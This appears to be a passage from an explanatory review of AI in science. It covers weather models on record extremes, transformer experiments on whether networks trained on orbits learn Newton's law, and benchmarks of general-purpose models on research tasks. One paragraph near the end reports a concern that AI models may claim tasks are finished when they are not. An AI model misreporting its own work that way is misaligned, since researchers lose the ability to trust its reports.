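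At two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in heat forecasts came from places and times where no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that didn't happen. On the heat records themselves, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful, since people stop heeding warnings that keep proving wrong, but they are not evidence that a system can predict unprecedented heat. The results for cold far beyond the record are better evidence that WeatherNext 2 can predict unprecedented weather, because its average error score on the cases that occurred was about half the physics-based ensemble's.

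For heat more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, the AI systems' lead grew to 55–62%. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and several may have come from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had also predicted such heat about eight times too often.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the earlier comparison may have favoured HRES because of the weather estimate used to check the forecasts. Researchers usually use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts its forecasts. The two often disagree about extremes. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

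Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and checked HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked both models against the same estimate. The table shows root-mean-square errors in two-day forecasts for records identified in ERA5.

| Forecast | Checked against ERA5 | Checked against the operational analysis |
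|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

When each model is scored against a different estimate of the weather, HRES looks much more accurate than GraphCast, with an error of 0.87°C compared with 1.42°C. GraphCast has the smaller error for heat when both are scored against ERA5, but HRES does when both are scored against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues had also used the operational analysis to score versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for live forecasting, and HRES was more accurate there too. The result for heat therefore depends on the reference, but HRES has the smaller wind error in both columns.

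The reply has the same problem, because its main results use the operational analysis, which WeatherNext 2's developers had used to fine-tune the model. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble better predicted whether heat records would occur 72 hours ahead, while WeatherNext 2 was better at 84 hours. The station measurements are valuable because neither AI system trained directly on them.

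*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) handles the mismatch between averages and single runs differently, by converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical procedure and scoring the probabilities. In most cases the AI models had more potential to predict extremes, and Pangu-Weather scored best on wind records from three days ahead. These scores are optimistic because the procedure is fitted to the same cases it is tested on. But they suggest that AI forecasts of extreme wind contain useful information even when the predicted speeds are too low.

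McGreivy and Hakim showed that reported AI successes often depend on weak baselines. Reported failures need equally strict checks of whether both systems made the same kind of forecast and were judged against the same data, and whether the score counted false alarms. Zhang and colleagues' finding on wind intensity holds up well under these checks. Their broader conclusion, that AI models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather, does not follow from their comparison.

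### A local record may be familiar weather

The reply doesn't show that AI models can extrapolate either. When Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, a global model's training data already included such heat from many other places. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out problems beyond the training distribution.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines a storm that brought 60 millimetres of rain to the area around Dubai in 12 hours in April 2024. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast more than 50 millimetres, although the highest amount there in its training data was 33 millimetres. The training data also contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more, so GraphCast need not have extrapolated from weaker storms.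 Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms in other regions "translocation".

To test this explanation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then fell to just over 30 millimetres, though it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. This is strong evidence that the network applies what it learns about storms elsewhere to Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate, because the altered data taught it that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 millimetres.

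The removed-cyclones experiment is better evidence on extrapolation, because the team deleted the strong storms instead of replacing them with false weak ones. The argument about averages doesn't undermine this evidence, since the control version gave the same kind of forecast and did much better. But the experiment tested only one older model on one kind of storm. Wessel and colleagues suggest more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. Doing this with a probabilistic model such as WeatherNext 2 would be the most direct way to settle the question.

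### Beyond the weather

Training on more kinds of physics might help a network cope with unfamiliar conditions. In the hope that it does, developers have built physics foundation models, which are trained on many physical processes so that people can reuse one network instead of building a new one for each equation. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), Chu, Liu and colleagues tested five designs on simulations of eight processes, including chemical reactions, turbulent fluids and waves. Each network received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

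Accuracy varied widely even under familiar conditions. On the Fisher–KPP equation, which can describe a population spreading into new territory, the typical error was about 1% of the size of the quantity being predicted. On waves, the worst network's error was 133%, higher than the 100% error from predicting zero everywhere.

Chu and colleagues then tested starting patterns simpler or more complex than those in training, which typically multiplied the error by 1.3. Changing the time between frames to a value outside the training range typically multiplied it by 1.9, and by about nine for waves. A physics-based program would handle the new interval by taking more or fewer time steps. A network that had learned how waves move could in principle use the five frames it received to work out how far they travel between frames.

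The usual remedies helped only in some cases. Shifting the training data towards more complex cases reduced the average error at unfamiliar time intervals from 43.6% to 42.4%. Training first on other physics worsened the results in 37.5% of the combinations of design and process, and the larger networks did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of comparisons. These networks are research models tested on simplified simulations, so the figures do not apply to weather forecasting. But they show that success in one physical regime is weak evidence of success in another, even for the same network. A developer who has shown that a weather model predicts record heat has to test it separately on record wind and rain.

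## Testing whether accurate prediction comes with knowledge of the law: planetary orbits

A network that had learned the law behind its training data should predict accurately under conditions it was not trained on. Planetary orbits are a good test case because the law is simple and well known, and because astronomers made accurate predictions long before they knew it.

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He could predict where Mars would be, but he had no good explanation of why the path was an ellipse, and his rule covered only orbits. In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law for the force between any two bodies:

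F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, the formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also explains tides and the paths of cannonballs, and it can be used to calculate a star's mass from the orbit of a planet around it. In 1846 astronomers used it to work out where an unknown planet should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and found Neptune. With Kepler's ellipses alone, they would have known that Uranus was off course, but not where to look for the cause.

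Newton's law therefore helps a scientist with a new question a great deal, though it adds little for someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next year. Keyon Vafa of Harvard explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that his team asked whether AI models had yet gone from accurate prediction to knowledge of the law, not whether they ever could.

### A network that predicts orbits

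Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict planetary positions. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, using Newton's laws but leaving out the planets' pull on one another. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, taken either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The network, which had 109 million weights, learned to predict the bins of the next position from the earlier ones, without being given any masses, speeds or forces.

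The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not trained on. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. The model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than that of a forecast in which the planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its current state: the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. Force and energy are also functions of that state. A network that had learned Newton's laws should therefore be able to learn new functions of the state from a few examples.

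Vafa and colleagues call their test of this an inductive bias probe. They invented a quantity by adding up the components of the state with random weights, calculated it for 100 examples, and retrained a copy of the network to predict it. They repeated this with 100 invented quantities, which gave them 100 retrained copies. They then ran every copy on the same new orbits and compared the predictions in pairs. For orbits x and x′, the comparison is

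d(x, x′) = average over all copies of (f(x) − f(x′))²

where f(x) is a copy's prediction for x. If two planets are in nearly the same state, every invented quantity is nearly the same for both, so d should be small. If their states are very different, d should usually be large. The probe does not score accuracy, because 100 examples allow more than one reasonable rule. Instead, the team compared the pattern of differences with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

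Unlike the oracle, copies of the network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in nearly the same state.

### Retraining the network to predict force

In a more direct test, the team retrained the network to predict the direction and strength of the gravitational force on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. An oracle given the true state and the same force values did well, so there was enough information to succeed.

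In a larger test, they retrained the network to predict only the strength of the force, on about 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a computer searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Applied to the oracle's predictions, the search found Newton's law in all five samples of test points. Applied to the network's predictions, it never did. The formula from the first sample was

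F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

where m₂ is the mass of the star. Apart from the sine term, this force grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier, the reverse of gravity on both counts. Another sample gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five formulas do not contain the distance at all.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the five samples were random draws from the same test set, and one retrained network made all the predictions. It seems more likely that no short formula describes the network's predictions, so the search returned a different formula that happened to fit each time.

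A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could calculate the force from positions alone, which might explain the network's failure. The larger test allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data. Those points reveal the product of the masses, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. The team also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This network did no better on the probe, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ. That force weakens with distance, but far too quickly at long range.

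### Enough of the board to choose a move

Vafa and colleagues found similar results in two simpler settings: a marker moving left or right along a line of up to five positions, and the board game Othello. They trained five types of network, including transformers, on records of play. The networks' top choice of next move was legal every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

Here the probe gives two scores, one for making the same prediction when the board is the same and one for making different predictions when the boards differ. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is chance level. On the line, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to rely on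 the board.

When the team retrained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This may be because training had rewarded only predicting the next move, and two boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for that purpose.

The networks still held a lot of useful information. After further training, the transformer first trained on game records correctly identified which player had more tiles 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still learn a related task well, although across the five types of network, those with better scores tended to do better on such tasks.

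### Three changes to the design

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the network represented positions, how it handled small errors, and how much of the past it could use.

The original network represented each of the 7,000 bins by a list of 768 numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins therefore began no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues tested how well it had learned this with a linear probe, which finds the weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that best matches a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. On the network's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

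In small experiments with a point moving back and forth, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins made the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and making up for it took about 2.2 times as much data. The team could improve the map by using fewer bins, or avoid the problem by giving coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers.

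Vafa and colleagues had found that ordinary numbers worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. To forecast a long orbit, a network has to take its own predictions as input, so each small error affects the next step. Bins limit the damage because every prediction has to fall in one of them. With ordinary numbers, the errors grew until the simulated planet fell into its star or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so that the network learned to recover from errors. With a moderate amount of noise, the network that used ordinary numbers forecast the next 50 positions more accurately than the best network with bins, at every training set size.

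These two changes improved the forecasts, but the resulting network still had no precise representation of force. That came from the third change, a limit on how many past positions the network could use. The reason is in the mathematics of motion. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

where r(t) is its position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last is the pull of gravity. The two latest positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only by calculating the effect of gravity. With 100 past positions there is another way, which is to work out the ellipse they lie on and continue along it.

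Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits and used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's measurements, such as its length, width and orientation. The table shows the R² of the best probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Measurements of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network could use only two positions, the probe left about 0.1% of the variation in force unexplained, compared with about 10% when it could use 100. Limits in between gave intermediate results. The same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, therefore learned a Newtonian solution instead of a Keplerian one when it had fewer past positions to work with.

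The networks with the longer history made better forecasts. An error in one point greatly changes a force calculated from two points, but has less effect on an ellipse fitted to 100. So a developer who chose between these networks by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian one.

The Newtonian network learned only part of Newton's law. Every simulated planet orbited a star of the same mass, so the network had to learn how gravity depends on distance but not on mass. The team also used one time interval instead of two. A linear probe is used to check whether information is present inside a network, while the test the original network failed required it to use that information on a new task.

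### Did retraining erase the knowledge?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original test damaged what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After they retrained the whole network on force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. The retraining had weakened the internal signals for speed and distance.

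They blame the narrow data used for retraining, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, where all the planets orbit one Sun. It is less convincing for the larger test, because Vafa and colleagues say they sampled stars with masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's.

Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In tests on a simulated supernova, no network had learned to predict the explosion well, and a linear probe for the explosion's energy was off by 140% on average. Retraining reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the new task from scratch. A good or bad result after retraining therefore doesn't clearly show what a network had learned before.

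Linear probes can also mislead, because they can find signs of a physical quantity in a network that has learned nothing. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that six untrained networks with random weights contained combinations of internal numbers that correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908. Internò and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that a linear probe on the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45. But even their good result had an average error of about 25%, which makes it a rough estimate of force rather than a precise law.

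Better evidence comes from changing the internal quantity and checking whether the predictions change as they should. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* does this with networks trained on video of a pendulum. The networks contained an energy-like quantity that should stay constant but slowly drifted during long forecasts. Correcting the drift improved 50-step forecasts in every network trained on a frictionless pendulum, while random changes of the same size usually made them worse. So those networks used the quantity, though imperfectly.

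The orbit experiments show that near-perfect predictions do not guarantee knowledge of the law. Vafa and colleagues' network forecast orbits very accurately, but although it may have contained rough information about force, it could not be retrained to predict gravity from a modest number of examples. The reply shows that this was a failure of one design and its training, because another transformer developed an accurate internal representation of the force. Showing that the redesigned network can also apply what it learned to new tasks would require running the inductive bias probe on it.

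### Who supplied the insight?

*From Kepler to Newton* describes its changes as simple, general assumptions that require little prior knowledge of the law. That is a fair description of the first two, because nearby places are similar in almost any physical system and almost any forecast has to tolerate small errors.

Limiting the network to two positions is a more specific choice. Liu and colleagues made it because they knew that Newton's equation of motion needs only the two latest positions. If they had gone by forecast accuracy, they would have chosen a longer history. They also knew to look for force inside the network. A large part of Newton's achievement was discovering that a planet's present position and velocity alone determine its future, and here the researchers supplied that knowledge. The network still had to find out for itself how gravity changes with distance.

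The limit would also have been wrong in some real cases. If an unseen planet is pulling on a visible one, as Neptune pulls on Uranus, the visible planet's last two positions do not determine the next. A network would need a longer history to detect the hidden planet's influence. The review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that imposing physics too rigidly on a network can suppress the effect researchers hope to find.

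Other successes also depended on human choices. The review contrasts the generic network with one that represents bodies and the forces between pairs of them. Researchers could recover Newton's law from the second network, but according to Vafa and colleagues, it had Newton's laws of motion built in. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) raises the same issue for Kepler's ellipses. It compares a program that fits a curve to the position of Mars in the sky with one that fits an orbit around the Sun, and notes that the second builds in some of Kepler's assumptions.

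Building in more physics does not reliably produce more knowledge of the law either. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the binned positions and tested several additions. Training the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU over five training runs. Calculating each body's motion from its position and movement relative to the others gave the best forecasts in the main comparison. But when the team retrained the networks to predict force from 25 labelled points per orbit, another design did best. It had extra training on how each body's representation changes over time, and it raised the agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. That result comes from a single training run and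 is still far from Newton's law.

The human contribution is not disqualifying. Newton also built on other people's ideas, including Galileo's work on motion. A researcher studying an unknown system could have a computer try many limits on how much of the past the network sees, then keep the one that predicts best under new conditions, such as a heavier star. If this search selected the Newtonian network, the person who set it up would deserve much less of the credit. Liu and colleagues expect such networks to do better far outside their training data, but they present this as speculation.

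### Data that fit more than one law

Sometimes the observations don't determine the law, so no design could find it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example with two forces. One weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity, and the other grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. In suitable units, both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. An object on a circular orbit at that distance moves identically under either force, so even a perfect recording of unlimited length cannot show which force is acting.

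Releasing the object from rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish the two forces, because its initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the gravity-like force and 2 under the spring-like one. The orbits in the studies above had many shapes and sizes, so this problem does not explain the original network's failure. But it does show that finding a law can require choosing a new experiment, which a network trained on a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

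General-purpose models can choose experiments, but Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a fixed task. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not find Newton's law. That law was certainly in all three models' training text, but the prompt did not label the numbers as forces. The test was small, and the models are now well over a year old.

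*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let newer models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with invented laws, and graded their predictions and explanations separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction error, about a fifth that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5, because a pass also required a correct explanation. Opus's explanations kept improving as it ran more experiments, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving significantly after four rounds, even though its predictions continued to get better.

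Some failures to explain were due to the data rather than the models. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) examines the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues made public and finds two in which the data could not separate the true law from a rival, so even a human physicist could only have guessed which was right. Models predicted these two worlds accurately in 15 cases, and their explanations failed in all 15. In worlds where the data could identify the law, explanations failed in five of the nine cases with accurate predictions.

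## Measuring general scientific ability separately

Systems that predict protein structures, storm tracks or band gaps cannot attempt other scientific work, so their scores are weak evidence of how close AI as a whole is to doing research. General-purpose models can attempt research, and since late 2025 several groups have tested them on it directly.

Older science tests had become too easy for AI models. One of them, GPQA, consists of multiple-choice questions that people with doctorates wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023, compared with 70% for experts, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. But answering multiple-choice questions, like predicting the shapes of proteins, is only a small part of a scientist's job.

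### What a test has to cover

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, defines "scientific general intelligence" as an AI's ability to carry out the whole cycle of inquiry on its own, with the versatility and proficiency of a human scientist. The cycle consists of finding and weighing existing knowledge, coming up with ideas, carrying out experiments, and interpreting the results. This is close to general scientific ability, except that the cycle has no separate step for choosing what to study.

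Scientists also have to guess which ideas will work, because they can't try them all, and sometimes have to work on problems unlike any they trained for. A good set of tests would measure both abilities.

Testing each part of research separately can give a misleading picture of the whole. If a project has five stages and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole project right only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, assuming it never notices a mistake. A model that checks its results and fixes its mistakes could do much better, but scores on separate stages don't show whether a model will do this.

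### Open-ended problems

FrontierScience, which Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2026, compares two kinds of question. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote problems with a single checkable answer, such as where a small body can stay at rest relative to two large bodies that orbit each other. Another 45 scientists wrote problems from their own research areas that should each take a researcher at least three to five hours. In one, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects the compound's electrons, light absorption and reactivity, and how chemists can make the change.

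GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad problems, and the older GPT-5 also scored 25% on the research problems.

The way the test is marked exaggerates a real gap. Another model marks each research answer out of ten against a list that the scientist drew up, and an answer needs seven points to pass. If a model had the same independent chance of earning each of the ten points, it would pass a quarter of the problems when that chance was about 54% and almost two-thirds when it was 70%. This is only a rough guide because real problems vary in difficulty, but it shows that a model can score 25% with answers that earn more than half the marks, and that modestly better answers could raise the score a great deal.

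The scientists also discarded or rewrote questions on which OpenAI's own models did well. This keeps the test useful for longer, but the first scores will be low however capable the models are. Few later scores are available. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects published scores, lists only Meta's Muse Spark, at 38.3%.

The Shanghai laboratory's own test, SGI-Bench, from December 2025, covers more of the cycle. It has over 1,000 tasks in ten fields, and the best model scored around 30 out of 100. When models had to work out a number from the scientific literature, they often got individual steps right but reached the exact answer less than 20% of the time. In computational experiments, their code usually ran but often gave the wrong result. Their research ideas tended to lack the detail needed to carry them out.

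For laboratory experiments, SGI-Bench tests only planning. The models write a procedure, and graders compare it with a reference. The models left out steps or put them in the wrong order. This grading method can penalise valid plans, because two laboratories can reach the same result by different procedures. It also doesn't measure whether a model would notice a problem during an experiment, such as a solution turning the wrong colour.

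### Analysing data

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on six kinds of data analysis. Most of the data were synthetic. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, proposed equations linking the variables, and the researchers used these to generate measurements. They kept the equations hidden and could use them to calculate the correct answer to every question. For each kind of analysis, the table gives an invented example and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score on open-ended questions.

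| Kind of analysis | Example, for plants in a drought | Open-ended | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How dry was the soil on average? | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Inferential | Does a difference between samples hold for the whole region? | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Exploratory | Which measurements rise and fall together? | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Causal | How much would watering change growth? | 52.8% | 40.8% |
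| Mechanistic | What process makes the leaves lose less water? | 47.0% | 83.0% |
| Predictive | How much water will a new plant lose? | 34.5% | 58.3% |

GPT-5.4 could usually pick the right mechanism from a list but found it less than half the time without one, and researchers rarely have such a list. On causal and exploratory questions, however, GPT-5.4 did worse when given options. Shi and colleagues suspect that the options encourage superficial pattern matching.

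Stronger models made fewer mistakes about what a question meant and which variables mattered. Their remaining errors were mostly in choosing an analysis method, working out how the variables were related, and drawing conclusions the data supported. A supervisor would be least likely to spot these errors at a glance, because the report would still look competent.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 5% of the open-ended questions right. After Shi and colleagues trained it on other questions from the same benchmark, it scored 53%, and another trained version scored 55%, compared with 58% for GPT-5.4. The better version beat GPT-5.4 on mechanistic questions.

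The small model probably learned the patterns of this benchmark, since the same templates produced the training and test questions. A few thousand examples are unlikely to have given it nearly the analytical ability of one of the best models of early 2026. In effect, Shi and colleagues turned a general-purpose model into something closer to a narrow system. A high score is therefore good evidence of general scientific ability only if the developers did not train for that kind of question. Outsiders often can't check this, as Tu's finding about Claude and protein sequences illustrates.

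### Forecasting scientific advances

A scientist with ten plausible ideas and money for two needs to know which are likely to work. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested whether frontier AI can make this kind of judgement in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026). They collected 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight fields and turned them into questions about whether an advance would happen, by what method and when.

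For advances later than its training data, GPT-5.4 chose the right method from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The methods it proposed itself scored an average of 5 out of 10. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

One question was whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no because such a specific finding seemed unlikely, but researchers had shown this. GPT-5.4 also wrongly answered yes to an altered version of the question, in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief.

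The 49% score is probably weaker evidence about foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its training cutoff, when the findings were already public. Its failure to tell real findings from altered ones in that earlier set has some cause other than difficulty with prediction. The model may not recall the papers, or it may treat every very specific claim as improbable, which is generally sensible but lowers its score in this format.

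Wu and colleagues also asked people to forecast 100 advances, and people did better than the model. They correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model, and chose the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. But the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and all 100 advances were in AI.

A newer model might well close the gap on methods. GPT-5.4 scored 79% on those questions across all fields, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether an advance would happen, so the human lead there may last longer. Some of that lead may come from memory, because the participants answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, but people can remember a result without realising it.

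The models also expected advances to come later than they did. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months too late on average. Wu and colleagues separately asked when AI models would reach 83% on a test of computer use. This happened in May 2026, and every model had predicted a later date.

### How quickly the scores go out of date

None of these results covers the models of late 2026. However, Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, allows a comparison across several generations of models. Its 70 tasks come from scientists' own work, such as reconstructing an image, calibrating a sensor or fitting a model to data. An AI agent does each task on a computer, and automatic tests check the files it produces. The organisers selected the tasks from 920 proposals, keeping those that were realistic, checkable and hard for the best models of the time.

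The organisers tested models in August 2026. OpenAI published new scores with its next model in early September, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores in full.

| Model | Published | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 10.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 30.0% |
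| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 52.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 64.6% |

The best score more than doubled in about a month, so by October the August figure was badly out of date as evidence that AI could not do scientific work. The SGI-Bench score of 30 out of 100, from December 2025, may also be out of date.

Progress was much slower on other science tests. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's scores rose from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, from 47.4% to 49.3% on an internal test of medicinal chemistry, and from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench. Terminal-Bench-Science rewards long, careful computer work that produces a checkable result, so the general improvement in coding agents probably explains much of the jump on that test.

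The models still fail at longer and less structured work. In November 2026, five of them had 12 hours each, with powerful chips, to work on 25 problems in machine-learning research. They had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five fell short of the target. The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities.

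Reliability is part of the difficulty. 科技行者's *AI科学家会撒谎吗* (2026) covers a test of twelve leading models on 97 tasks in quantum chemistry, molecular simulation and materials science. The models did badly, and the article focuses on whether a scientist can trust a model that reports a task as finished. Structure predictors, by contrast, give a confidence score that CASP has found reliable.

### What general-purpose models did in 2026

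Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds on tasks with known answers. In 2026, models also solved many problems that nobody had solved before, which is a different kind of evidence.

Most of it came from mathematics. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems right in a test called First Proof. In September GPT-6 Astra helped mathematicians show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240 shortly before. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an internal model had produced, some with proofs that a computer can check, according to *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026).

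On 20 November, a proof appeared of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

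In theoretical physics, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), one concerns the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space turns into a black hole. The other belongs to the modular bootstrap, a method that uses consistency conditions to narrow down which quantum theories are possible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) reports that the preprint on the transition names the system only as an internal Claude research model, so outsiders can't tell from the preprint whether the released version did the calculation.

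In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI's accuracy was 83% on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The physicians could consult reference materials, which makes them a better baseline than unaided doctors. But they were generalists, and a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so the study does not show that the system beats the best human diagnosticians.

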